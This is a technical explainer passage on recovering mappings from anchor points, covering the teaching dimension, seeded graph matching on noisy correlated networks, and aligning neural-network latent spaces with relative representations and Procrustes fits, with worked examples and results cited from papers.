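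The general rule applies to any class *H* of candidate mappings, with or without symmetry. Anchors at a given set of elements are sure to identify the right candidate exactly when no two members of *H* agree on all of those elements. For example, two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most *k* agree at no more than *k* points, so *k* + 1 anchors determine such a polynomial.

If *H* contains every possible mapping, anchors give no information about unlabelled elements, except that when the mapping must be one to one, the last element has to take the only counterpart left. On an infinite set, no finite number of anchors is enough.

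In two or more dimensions, no finite number of anchors is enough to determine the mapping, even if it must be continuous and preserve the data's distribution. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a square. However many anchors there are, some small disc in the square contains none of them. Each ring of this disc can be rotated about the disc's centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the rim. This rearrangement is continuous and invertible, keeps the points evenly spread, and leaves every anchor in place, but it moves points inside the disc. Applying it before the intended mapping gives a wrong mapping that still matches every anchor and meets both requirements. Adding anchors only makes the anchor-free discs smaller. On a line, the only such rearrangements are the identity and the reversal of ranks, so one anchor away from the median is enough.

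This is why Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues needed an assumption about which inputs influence which outputs before a single anchor could suffice.

### Teaching a mapping by examples

Learning theory has a closely related count. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who knows a target concept, a rule that answers yes or no for each instance, and chooses labelled examples to convey it. The examples must rule out every other concept in the class *C*, so that any learner consistent with them ends up with the target. This excludes codes in which the choice of examples secretly names the answer. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest target:

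td(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of the length of the shortest list of examples that only *c* fits.

The teacher can use different examples for different targets, whereas someone who picks anchors without knowing the mapping must choose places that work for every candidate. For ties due to symmetry, both need the same number, *b*. Whatever *T* is, *T* and *T* ∘ *g* disagree at exactly the elements that *g* moves, so a base works for every target.

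The counts can differ greatly for other classes. In the earlier example of ten machines with two ports each, a provisional mapping may have swapped the ports on some machines.

| What is known | Candidates | Anchors if the chooser knows the answer | Anchors if the chooser doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of machines may be wrong | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| At most one machine is wrong | 11 | 1 if one is wrong, 10 if none is | 10 |
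| Exactly one machine is wrong | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The last column counts anchors whose places the chooser fixes in advance. The second case has a teaching dimension of 10, which is |*C*| − 1, the largest possible value for any class *C*. Each anchor at a correctly mapped machine rules out only one alternative, so confirming that the whole mapping is correct takes an anchor at every machine. Allowing all 1,024 combinations gives about a hundred times as many candidates but requires no more anchors, because each anchor halves the number that remain. Goldman and Kearns prove a similar logarithmic bound for any class in which the exclusive-or of any two concepts is also a member.

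They also show that finding the shortest list of examples for a given target is equivalent to the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. Each rival is an item to cover, and each possible example covers the rivals it contradicts. However, the hardest target can be exceptional. Whenever the teaching dimension is |*C*| − 1, removing one particular concept reduces it to 1. For the machines, that concept is the provisional mapping with no errors.

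## Match two noisy networks from a few seeds

The previous section's counts assume that the two systems have exactly the same structure, but real networks seldom do. Two colleagues may email each other every day and never speak by phone, so the email graph has an edge that the phone graph lacks. When no mapping fits perfectly, the usual aim is to find the one with the fewest disagreements, which are pairs of vertices that are adjacent in one graph but whose counterparts are not adjacent in the other. Anchors, which this field calls seeds, now have to outweigh noise as well as break ties.

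### Two copies of a hidden graph

Most of the theory uses the correlated Erdős–Rényi model, which generates both networks from a hidden parent graph:

1. Start with *n* vertices and join each pair with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs.
2. Make two copies of this parent. In each copy, keep every edge with probability *s*, again independently.
3. Relabel the vertices of the second copy at random.

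The task is to undo the relabelling. Suppose *n* is 10,000, the parent's average degree (the number of neighbours per vertex) is 20, and *s* is 0.8. A vertex then has on average 16 neighbours in each copy, but only 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 of its edges appear in both, and these shared edges are the evidence for the correct mapping.

Some papers use ρ instead of *s*, where ρ is the correlation between an edge's presence in one copy and its presence in the other. The two parameters are nearly equal in sparse graphs, because ρ = *s*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *ps*). The model leaves out the hubs and close-knit groups of real networks. The results below also assume that every seed is correct.

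### Count shared seeds

The simplest method takes each pair of unmatched vertices, *u* in the first graph and *v* in the second, and counts the seeds adjacent to *u* whose counterparts are adjacent to *v*. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total count. This step is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time proportional to the cube of the number of unmatched vertices.

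For example, suppose each graph has six seeds and two unmatched vertices. In the first graph, *u*₁ is adjacent to seeds 1 to 5 and *u*₂ to seeds 4 to 6. In the second, *v*₁ is adjacent to seeds 1 to 3 and *v*₂ to seeds 2 to 6.

| Shared seeds | *v*₁ | *v*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 3 | 4 |
| *u*₂ | 0 | 3 |

A greedy method takes the highest count first, so it pairs *u*₁ with *v*₂. That leaves *u*₂ with *v*₁, for a total of 4. The Hungarian algorithm pairs *u*₁ with *v*₁ and *u*₂ with *v*₂, for a total of 6.

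The pairing with the most shared seeds also has the fewest disagreements on edges between seeds and unmatched vertices. For a pair (*u*, *v*), the number of disagreements is the number of seeds adjacent to *u*, plus the number adjacent to *v*, minus twice the number they share. Summed over all pairs, the first two terms give the same total in every complete pairing, so only the number of shared seeds changes the total number of disagreements.

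Each seed counts towards a correct pair with probability *ps*² and towards a wrong pair with probability *p*²*s*². With 1,000 seeds in the network of 10,000 vertices, a correct pair shares 1.28 seeds on average and a wrong pair shares 0.003. A correct pair therefore stands out if it shares any seeds, but 28 percent of correct pairs share none.

### How many seeds are enough

In dense graphs, a number of seeds proportional to log *n* is enough to recover the whole mapping almost surely once the network is large. *Seeded Graph Matching for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (Lyzinski, Fishkind and Priebe, 2013) proves this for a method that counts shared seeds, assuming that the edge probability and the correlation both stay away from 0 and 1 as the network grows. With fewer seeds than some smaller multiple of log *n*, the expected number of wrong mappings that beat the correct one grows without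 limit.

The theorem doesn't specify the multiples. Shirani, Garg and Erkip (2017), in *Seeded Graph Matching*, give one for a related method. They pair two vertices if their edges to the seeds agree about as often as the correlation predicts and no other candidate passes this test. Vertices without a unique partner wait for a second round, in which the pairs already matched serve as extra seeds. This succeeds, in large networks, with 2 log₂ *n* / *I* seeds. Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that an edge's presence in one graph reveals about its presence in the other. It takes log₂ *n* bits to single out one vertex among *n*, and each seed supplies about *I* of them. The factor of two arises because the method has to rule out about *n* wrong candidates for each of *n* vertices. If half of all possible edges are present, the formula gives:

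| Correlation | Bits per seed | Seeds for 10,000 vertices | Seeds for a million vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 141 | 212 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 915 | 1,373 |

Making the network 100 times larger requires only 50% more seeds, but lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 requires more than six times as many.

In sparse graphs, the main obstacle is vertices that have no shared edges. *Exact Recovery for Seeded Graph Matching* (Fraiman and Nisenzon, 2026) studies the case where seeds cover almost the whole network. The parent has average degree λ log *n*, and *n*^(1−α) vertices are unknown. A vertex has λ*s*² log *n* shared edges on average, so it has none with probability about *n*^(−λ*s*²). The expected number of unknown vertices with no shared edges is therefore about *n*^(1−α−λ*s*²).

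If λ*s*² is less than 1 − α, this number grows with the network. Two vertices without shared edges give no evidence about which is which, so no method that treats the labels as arbitrary can recover the full mapping with probability much above one half. If λ*s*² is greater than 1 − α, the number shrinks to zero, and counting shared seeds recovers every vertex with probability approaching one. Fraiman and Nisenzon prove this for networks with two equal communities, where edges within a community may be more common than edges between the two. Wang and colleagues had already found the same threshold for networks without communities.

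The condition simplifies to a rule that the average number of shared edges per vertex must exceed the natural logarithm of the number of unknown vertices. For *n* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.8, with no seeds, α is 0 and λ must exceed 1/0.64 = 1.56. Since log 10,000 is 9.21, the parent's average degree must exceed 14.4. When only 100 vertices are unknown, α is ½ and the required degree is half as large:

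| Unknown vertices | Average parent degree required |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 |

The top row has no seeds to count, so it is a limit for any method. Even 9,900 seeds only halve the required degree, because seeds can't help identify a vertex that has lost all its shared edges.

### Let each match support the next

With few seeds in a sparse network, most vertices aren't adjacent to any seed. If the network with an average parent degree of 20 has only 100 seeds, 88 percent of correct pairs share none. Percolation matching gets round this by using each accepted pair as a new seed. Yartseva and Grossglauser analysed it in *On the Performance of Percolation Graph Matching* (2013). The algorithm begins with the seeds as its matched pairs and works as follows:

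1. Take a matched pair (*i*, *j*) that the algorithm hasn't used yet.
2. Give one mark to every pair (*u*, *v*) in which *u* is a neighbour of *i* and *v* is a neighbour of *j*.
3. Accept any pair of unmatched vertices that has at least *r* marks.
4. Repeat until there are no unused pairs.

The outcome changes abruptly at a critical number of seeds. Below it, the process dies out after a few matches; above it, the process spreads to almost the whole network. The critical number is

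*a* = (1 − 1/*r*)*t*, where *t* is the (*r* − 1)th root of (*r* − 1)! / (*n*(*ps*²)ʳ).

To see why, suppose the algorithm has used *t* pairs, all of them correct. Each remaining correct pair has *ps*²*t* marks on average. While this average is small, the probability of reaching *r* marks is about (*ps*²*t*)ʳ/*r*!, so the algorithm has accepted about *n*(*ps*²*t*)ʳ/*r*! pairs in addition to its *a* seeds. It runs out of unused pairs if this total falls to *t*. The number of unused pairs is smallest when each pair used produces one new match, which gives the value of *t* above. At that point there are *t*/*r* new matches, so the seeds have to supply the other *t* − *t*/*r*.

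A low value of *r* requires few seeds but lets in wrong pairs. Suppose the network has 10,000 vertices, an average parent degree of 50 and *s* = 0.8:

| Marks required (*r*) | Critical number of seeds | Wrong pairs expected to qualify by the tightest point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 52 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 134 | 0.0003 |

With *r* = 2, the algorithm is likely to accept a wrong pair when it has only about ten matches, and that pair then adds marks to other pairs. Wrong pairs start to qualify much later with *r* = 4, when most of their vertices already have correct partners. The formula assumes that *ps*²*t* is small. Without that approximation, the same argument gives about 160 seeds for *r* = 4 instead of 134.

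If the average degree stays fixed as the network grows, the critical number of seeds is a fixed share of the vertices, 1.3 percent in the last row. *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics* (Mossel and Xu, 2020) gives a method that needs far fewer. It uses seeds several steps away from a vertex, so a small set of seeds can help match many more vertices. In sparse graphs whose average degree is below *n*^ε, for a small constant ε, about *n*^(3ε) seeds are enough, and in dense graphs a multiple of log *n* is enough. The sparse figure is the cube of the degree limit, so a network of a billion vertices with an average degree just under 30 would need about 27,000 seeds, or one vertex in 37,000, ignoring constant factors.

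### Use the edges among unmatched vertices

SGM (short for seeded graph matching) also uses edges between unmatched vertices, but it revises all the pairs together instead of accepting them one at a time. Its objective is the number of edges that the mapping preserves. This is hard to maximise over one-to-one pairings, because the value of pairing *u* with *v* depends on where their neighbours go. SGM therefore allows fractional pairings. Each unmatched *u* divides a total weight of one among the possible partners, and each *v* receives a total weight of one. If there are *m* unmatched vertices in each graph, all the weights start at 1/*m*. Lyzinski and colleagues describe the steps:

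1. Score each pair (*u*, *v*) by the number of seeds they share, plus the total weight of all pairs made up of one unmatched neighbour of *u* and one of *v*.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.
3. Move the weights towards this pairing, and stop at the point along the way where the objective is highest.
4. Repeat until the weights settle or 20 rounds have passed, then round them to the nearest one-to-one pairing.

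In the first round, all the weights are equal, so the second part of the score is the product of the two vertices' degrees among unmatched vertices, divided by *m*. Without seeds, step 2 would pair vertices in order of degree. Seeds make some of the matches in the first pairing reliable, and these matches make the weighted counts more informative in the next round.

Lyzinski and colleagues compared SGM with counting shared seeds on simulated graphs of 300 vertices with half of all possible edges present. At every correlation above 0.1, counting shared seeds needed more seeds than SGM to reach the same accuracy. At 0.1 it could do better, because the edges among unmatched vertices added more noise than information.

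### What seeds buy

Seeds can supply information that the graphs lack. For example, they lower the required degree from 14.4 to 7.2, and between those values no method could recover the whole mapping without seeds. But in many networks the graphs already determine the mapping, and seeds just reduce the computation needed to find it.

Lyzinski and colleagues prove that if ρ is at least a constant times √(log *n* / (*np*)), the correct mapping almost surely has the fewest disagreements in a large network, even without seeds. For 10,000 vertices and *p* = ½, the square root is only 0.04. But nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the mapping with the fewest disagreements. In the simulations with 300 vertices, SGM without seeds matched identical graphs perfectly but did little better than chance when the correlation was even modestly below one.

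Relaxing the problem to fractional pairings doesn't remove this difficulty. *Graph Matching* (Lyzinski, Fishkind and colleagues, 2014) compares two relaxations for graphs whose edge probabilities all lie between some α and 1 − α. Without seeds, SGM's objective almost always has its best value at the correct mapping if (1 − α)(1 − ρ) is less than ½, but a search can get stuck in one of its many local optima. A common alternative minimises the squared disagreement between the graphs under a fractional pairing. This problem is convex, so it can be solved exactly, but the correct mapping is almost never a solution unless the graphs are identical.

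In tests of several algorithms on graphs of 150 vertices, none could find the correct mapping at correlations between 0.44 and 0.7, even though the theory guarantees, with high probability, that this mapping is optimal above 0.44. The best results came from solving the convex problem first and starting the other search from its solution.

More recent algorithms have closed part of this gap. The algorithm in *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) matches sparse graphs without seeds in time only slightly above *n*² whenever *s* is a constant above √0.338, or about 0.58. The average degree must grow with the network, but no faster than a power of log *n*. In such a network, the first few steps out from most vertices look like a tree. The algorithm compares the trees that start at the neighbours of *u* with those that start at the neighbours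 of *v*, and accepts (*u*, *v*) if it finds five separate pairs of neighbours whose trees are similar enough to come from the same parent graph.

An earlier version of this test required only three pairs of neighbours and made a small share of wrong matches, but five pairs are enough to avoid them. If the two graphs are overlaid with the correct vertices aligned, each pair of neighbours that supports a wrong match corresponds to a short path between the two mismatched vertices. Three pairs guarantee at least two different paths, which form a loop, and a few vertices lie near a short loop. Five pairs guarantee at least three paths and therefore two loops close together, which a large network of this kind almost surely does not contain.

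The resulting matches cover nearly every vertex and, with high probability, contain no errors. Cheng and colleagues then use these matches as seeds. They repeatedly add the unmatched pair with the most matched neighbours in common and update the counts after each addition. This recovers the whole mapping if the average number of shared edges per vertex exceeds log *n* by a fixed percentage, which is close to the limit for any method without seeds.

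Results on low-degree polynomial algorithms, a broad class, suggest but do not prove that without seeds, no polynomial-time method can match even a fixed fraction of a sparse network when *s* is below about 0.58. Fraiman and Nisenzon's result does not have this limit. For example, at *s* = 0.5, with all but 100 of 10,000 vertices known, counting shared seeds requires an average parent degree of 18.4.

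### Seeds without correlated edges

Two networks can also be similar without having correlated edges. Suppose popular people are more likely to form friendships, but each friendship forms independently in each network. Popular people will then tend to have many friends in both. But once we know how likely two people are to be friends, knowing whether they are friends in one network doesn't help us predict whether they are friends in the other.

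Fishkind, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment Strength and Correlation for Graphs*, combine the two kinds of similarity into one number. They measure how much edge probabilities vary within a graph by ρ_h = σ²/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the mean edge probability and σ² is its variance. The total correlation ρ_T then satisfies

1 − ρ_T = (1 − ρ_e)(1 − ρ_h),

where ρ_e is the ordinary correlation between edges. An edge correlation of 0.1 and a variation of 0.1 therefore give a total of 0.19. In simulations with 850 unmatched vertices, SGM's success depended on this total and hardly at all on how the two parts contributed to it:

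| Seeds | Share of possible edges present | Total correlation at which SGM began to recover every vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 0.58 |

Fishkind and colleagues varied the edge probabilities only by drawing them evenly from an interval, and they don't expect total correlation alone to predict success for every kind of graph.

Qi, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically perfect seeded graph matching without edge correlation (and applications to inference)*, prove that seeds can recover a mapping when ρ_e is zero. In their model, each vertex has a hidden position in *d*-dimensional space, and the probability of an edge is the dot product of its two endpoints' positions. The networks share these positions, but their edges are drawn independently. The algorithm, OmniMatch, estimates the seeds' positions from all the networks together, estimates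 each remaining vertex's position from its edges to the seeds, and then pairs vertices whose estimated positions are close. Dot products don't change when the whole space rotates, so separate estimates for each network could differ by a rotation. Estimating the seeds' positions jointly avoids this ambiguity.

The theorem covers about *s*^α unmatched vertices, where *s* is now the number of seeds and α is any number below both 2 and *d*/4. The *d*/4 limit comes from how close together the points are. With *s* seeds, the error in a position is about 1/√*s*, ignoring logarithms. Among *u* random points in *d* dimensions, the closest two are about *u*^(−2/*d*) apart. The errors are smaller than this gap only if *u* is less than about *s*^(*d*/4). In two dimensions the guarantee is weak, since 900 seeds would cover only about 30 vertices even with favourable constants. Higher dimensions allow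 more vertices per seed, but the constants in the proof also grow quickly.

Qi and colleagues also assume that no large group of vertices shares the same position. If every vertex has the same position, the model becomes an Erdős–Rényi graph, and with independent edges every mapping is equally likely to have the fewest disagreements. If the vertices fall into a few groups with one position each, OmniMatch can match the groups but can't distinguish vertices within a group.

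In simulations with two-dimensional positions, OmniMatch was more accurate than SGM, but with 50 seeds in a network of 1,000 vertices, the correct partner was among the nine nearest candidates for only about 31 vertices. OmniMatch also beat SGM at pairing 1,000 English sentences with their Zulu translations, using only the similarities between sentences within each language. It needed many more dimensions for this task than the standard rule for choosing them would give.

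### Real networks

Fraiman and Nisenzon tested several methods with 90 percent of the vertices as seeds, or 99 percent for the network of internet operators:

| Networks | Vertices | Accuracy, counting shared seeds | Accuracy, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and English Wikipedia pages | 1,382 | 83% | 84% |
| Enron emails | 184 | 55% | 83% |
| Internet operators | 10,000 | 69% | 88% |

Both methods scored 100 percent on a Facebook network and on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Surprisingly, using the edges among the unknown vertices raised the Enron score by 28 percentage points, even though only about 18 vertices were unknown. On simulated networks of 1,000 vertices, counting shared seeds scored 87 percent. The stated settings imply a higher score, because a correct pair should share about 12 seeds on average and a wrong pair fewer than one.

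Lyzinski and colleagues (2013) used far fewer seeds to match brain scans from two medical centres. Each scan gives a graph of 70 brain regions, with edges weighted by the number of nerve-fibre bundles between them. They matched every scan from one centre to every scan from the other and measured accuracy on the regions that weren't seeds:

| Seeds | Counting shared seeds | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.8% |
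| 10 | 29.9% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 68.4% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 78.8% |
| 40 | 80.9% | 85.1% |

Much of the early gain came from distinguishing the left hemisphere from the right. Without seeds, the method assigned 43.8 percent of regions to the wrong hemisphere, which is close to chance. Ten seeds reduced this to 4.3 percent with SGM and 15.1 percent with counting shared seeds. Other errors persisted. For example, SGM matched one region to the same wrong partner in 21 to 24 percent of cases, whether it had 10 seeds or 40, which suggests that the scans from the two centres really differ there.

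SGM was more accurate on average than counting shared seeds at every number of seeds, but not for every set of seeds. Lyzinski and colleagues drew 200 random sets at each size from 10 to 50 for one pair of brains, and at every size, counting shared seeds was more accurate for some sets. In those cases, the edges among unmatched regions reduced SGM's accuracy, because the edges to well-placed seeds already contained most of the useful information.

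## Locate new points by their similarity to anchors

In a graph, a vertex's edges to the seeds help identify its counterpart. Points in a neural network's latent space have no edges, but the angles between a point and all the anchors can identify it in much the same way.

### Why the coordinates differ

Many networks consist of an encoder, which turns an input into a latent point *z*, and a decoder, which turns *z* into an output such as a label or an image. Suppose the decoder begins by multiplying *z* by a matrix *W*. If you rotate every latent point by an orthogonal matrix *Q* and replace *W* with *WQ*ᵀ, the decoder computes *WQ*ᵀ*Qz* = *Wz*, so the outputs don't change. Training therefore doesn't favour any one orientation, and the one that results depends largely on the random initial weights. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that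 the same is true of models trained to place similar items close together, because their losses usually depend only on distances or dot products.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes two image classifiers that represent the same Persian cat, one with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048 numbers that have no visible relation to the first 512.

The algebra also allows any invertible matrix *A* in place of *Q*, with *WA*⁻¹ in place of *WQ*ᵀ, so two equally good networks could stretch their latent spaces differently as well as rotate them. Experiments show, however, that the spaces often differ by little more than a rotation. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, several times on the MNIST digits. The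 latent spaces had different coordinates but nearly the same distances between points, which the researchers attribute to biases in the training process.

### Replace coordinates with similarities

Moschella and colleagues choose *k* inputs as anchors and run them through both networks. Each network then describes a point *x* by its cosine similarities to its own copies of the anchors *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ:

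*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ)), where cos(*x*, *a*) = *x*ᵀ*a* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*a*‖).

This is the relative representation of *x*. To see that rotation and rescaling cancel, suppose the second network's points are *cQx*, with *Q* orthogonal and *c* positive. Then

cos(*cQx*, *cQa*) = *c*²*x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qa* / (*c*²‖*x*‖ ‖*a*‖) = cos(*x*, *a*),

because *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity and *Q* preserves lengths. Reflections cancel too, since they are also orthogonal. Nobody has to work out what *Q* is.

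Here is an example in two dimensions with two anchors. The second column of coordinates rotates the first by 90 degrees anticlockwise, and the last two show changes that don't cancel:

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | Rotated, then shifted by (3, 0) | Original with first axis doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor *a*₁ | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Anchor *a*₂ | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−1, 3) | (6, 4) |
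| Point *x* | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (8, 3) |
| *r*(*x*) | (0.80, 0.96) | (0.80, 0.96) | (0.55, 0.95) | (0.94, 0.97) |

One anchor is not enough, because (4, 3) and (4, −3) both have a similarity of 0.80 to *a*₁. The second anchor separates them, because (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to *a*₂ and (4, 3) does not. However, adding more anchors cannot separate (4, 3) from (8, 6), because they lie in the same direction and cosine similarity does not depend on length.

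A relative representation can also be converted back into coordinates. In the rotated space, the anchors scaled to unit length are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). A unit vector (*u*, *v*) with similarities 0.80 and 0.96 to these anchors must satisfy *v* = 0.80 and −0.8*u* + 0.6*v* = 0.96, so it is (−0.6, 0.8), the direction of (−3, 4). *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) develops this idea so that one relative space can feed decoders built for different absolute spaces. It first centres each space at zero, whereas Moschella and colleagues rely on the networks' own normalisation for centring.

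### Fit the map directly

The alternative is to use the anchor pairs to estimate the map itself. Put the first network's anchors in the columns of a matrix *X* and their counterparts in the columns of *Y*. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal *Q* that minimises ‖*QX* − *Y*‖², the sum of squared distances between the mapped anchors and their targets. Peter Schönemann published a simple solution in 1966:

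1. Compute the singular value decomposition *YX*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σᵢ ≥ 0.
2. Set *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

We can see why this works by expanding the squared error as ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*QXY*ᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *Q*, so the best *Q* maximizes the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into Σᵢ σᵢ*m*ᵢᵢ, where *M* = *U*ᵀ*QV*. *M* is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when *M* is the identity, which means *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

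With the two anchors in the example, this recovers the 90-degree rotation exactly and sends (4, 3) to (−3, 4). If the anchors span only *d* − 1 of the *d* dimensions, one σᵢ is zero and *M* can have either 1 or −1 in that place. These choices give the two mappings, differing by a reflection, that remain when a rotation or reflection has one anchor too few. Software returns one of them without warning, but checking for singular values near zero can detect the problem. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes heavy weight, so a few mislabelled pairs can distort the fit.

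Dropping the orthogonality condition gives ordinary least squares, with the solution *A* = *YX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹ when the anchors span the space. This linear map can stretch some directions more than others, but it can also fit noise more easily. In 768 dimensions it has 589,824 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, and with 768 linearly independent anchors it fits every pair exactly, including any errors. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by penalising large entries in *A*, which replaces *XX*ᵀ with *XX*ᵀ + α*I* for some α > 0. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies all three kinds of map between face-recognition networks and includes the ridge penalty for cases with few training pairs.

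Maystre and colleagues prove that if the dot products among *D*-dimensional points differ between the two spaces by at most δ, in root mean square, then after Procrustes alignment the mean squared distance between counterparts is at most √(2*D*) δ. The bound covers only the points used to fit the alignment. For unit vectors with *D* = 768 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.39, which means an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80. In 21 pairings of text models, the actual distances were well below the bound.

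### Which method to use

A fitted map is the better choice when you want to reuse an existing decoder, because its output is in coordinates that the decoder already accepts. A decoder for relative representations must be trained on them at least once. Relative representations suit comparisons among many networks, since no network has to serve as the reference, and with *k* anchors every list has *k* entries whatever the networks' dimensions. (A Procrustes fit between spaces of different sizes first has to pad the smaller one with zeros.)

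Among fitted maps, an orthogonal one is safer when pairs are scarce or the source's geometry is worth preserving. An unconstrained linear map makes sense when there are many pairs and the two spaces are stretched differently.

Maystre and colleagues compared orthogonal and linear maps on text search. They kept one model's vectors for the documents, used another model for the queries, and fitted each map using 10,000 documents that both models had processed. Without alignment, search failed almost completely. When the new query model was stronger than the old one, orthogonal maps consistently outperformed linear ones, although linear maps fitted the anchors at least as closely. This is probably because a linear map distorts the stronger model's geometry to match the weaker one's. When the new query model was weaker, the linear map sometimes did better.

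### Stitch one network's encoder to another's decoder

Zero-shot stitching feeds the output of one network's encoder into another's decoder without further training. It is a practical test of whether two spaces have been matched, because the decoder can succeed only if the points are in the positions it was trained to decode.

Moschella and colleagues first stitched the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of another that differed only in its random seed. With ordinary coordinates, the average reconstruction error over four image datasets was 100.6. Relative representations with 500 anchors reduced it to 8.2. The error was 2.8 when each decoder received points from its own encoder.

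They then trained a classifier on English product reviews and connected it to encoders for other languages. The anchors were either English reviews with machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, out of 100:

| Language of the encoder | Ordinary coordinates | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
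| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The classifier chose between two ratings, so the results in the first column are close to chance for the foreign languages. The anchors evidently don't need to resemble the task data, as long as both encoders can process them.

A year later, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, found that fitted maps worked better. They joined encoders and classifiers from different networks in every combination, with about as many random anchors as dimensions, and averaged the scores:

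| Dataset | No stitching | Relative | Linear | Affine | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For these scores, Maiorca and colleagues gave every coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one before fitting the maps. This doesn't explain why the orthogonal map scored higher than relative representations, because scaling the points to unit length instead lowered the orthogonal map's image scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. The affine map probably did better than the linear one because of how they were fitted, since a shift has little to correct when the data are centred. They fitted the linear map by least squares, which fits the noise closely when there are about as many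 anchors as dimensions, and the affine map by gradient descent, which may stop before it fits the noise that closely.

More recent results for Procrustes are also good when the networks are alike. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* used an orthogonal Procrustes fit between two networks of identical design to get its near-perfect stitching on MNIST with 1,024 anchors. Maystre and colleagues trained a version of a film-recommendation model for each of four consecutive months, using the previous six months of ratings each time. An orthogonal map back to the original version was the best of several methods at finding similar films across versions. For predicting a film's genre, it beat a linear map but did worse than methods that changed the training.

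Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, found a clearer limit. They trained networks to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, and stitched them using 32 anchors. The table gives the mean squared forecasting error for two designs, a multilayer perceptron and a transformer:

| Encoder | Decoder | Ordinary coordinates | Relative representations |
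|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Perceptron | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Perceptron | Transformer | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | Perceptron | 1.54 | 2.02 |

The data have unit variance, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Relative representations reduced the error by more than three quarters when both halves had the same design, but increased it when the designs differed. Results varied more for variants of these designs, though stitching still worked best when both halves came from the same family.

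Good performance doesn't guarantee compatible geometry either. Kucukahmetler and colleagues compared each network's relative representations with those of the true Lorenz system. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had an average similarity of 0.91. Transformers forecast slightly more accurately but scored 0.73.

### How many anchors

Once points and anchors have unit length, a point's relative representation is its dot products with the *k* anchors. If *k* is less than the dimension *d*, the representation misses some directions. Anchors that nearly repeat one another add little, and Moschella and colleagues note that using the same point for every anchor reduces the representation to a single number. But latent points often vary appreciably in far fewer than *d* directions, and this smaller number, the effective dimension, is a better guide to how many well-spread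 anchors are needed.

With a fixed image encoder, Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added anchors. When the network trained on its relative representations from the start, more anchors didn't always help, and some runs collapsed. In their image experiments, stitching reduced accuracy most when the classifier had been trained on RexNet, the only network with more dimensions than anchors. This suggests that there were too few anchors, but RexNet is a convolutional network and the others were vision transformers, so its design may also be responsible.

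Kucukahmetler and colleagues varied the number of anchors from 1 to 999 for one Lorenz-63 forecaster, drawing 30 random sets at each size. They measured alignment by correlating the forecaster's anchor similarities with those of the true system. The mean correlation levelled off at about 0.74 with roughly 16 anchors, while the variation between sets kept falling as anchors were added. When the forecaster and the true system used different anchors, the correlation was near zero at every size.

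This sweep shows how many anchors are needed to estimate the agreement between two spaces, which may differ from the number needed to locate a point accurately. Since the mean stayed at 0.74 with 999 anchors, the remaining disagreement reflects a real difference between the spaces. Fitting an accurate map can take many more pairs. In Maystre and colleagues' text-search experiments, performance levelled off at around 10,000 pairs, whereas an exact rotation in 768 dimensions needs only 768.

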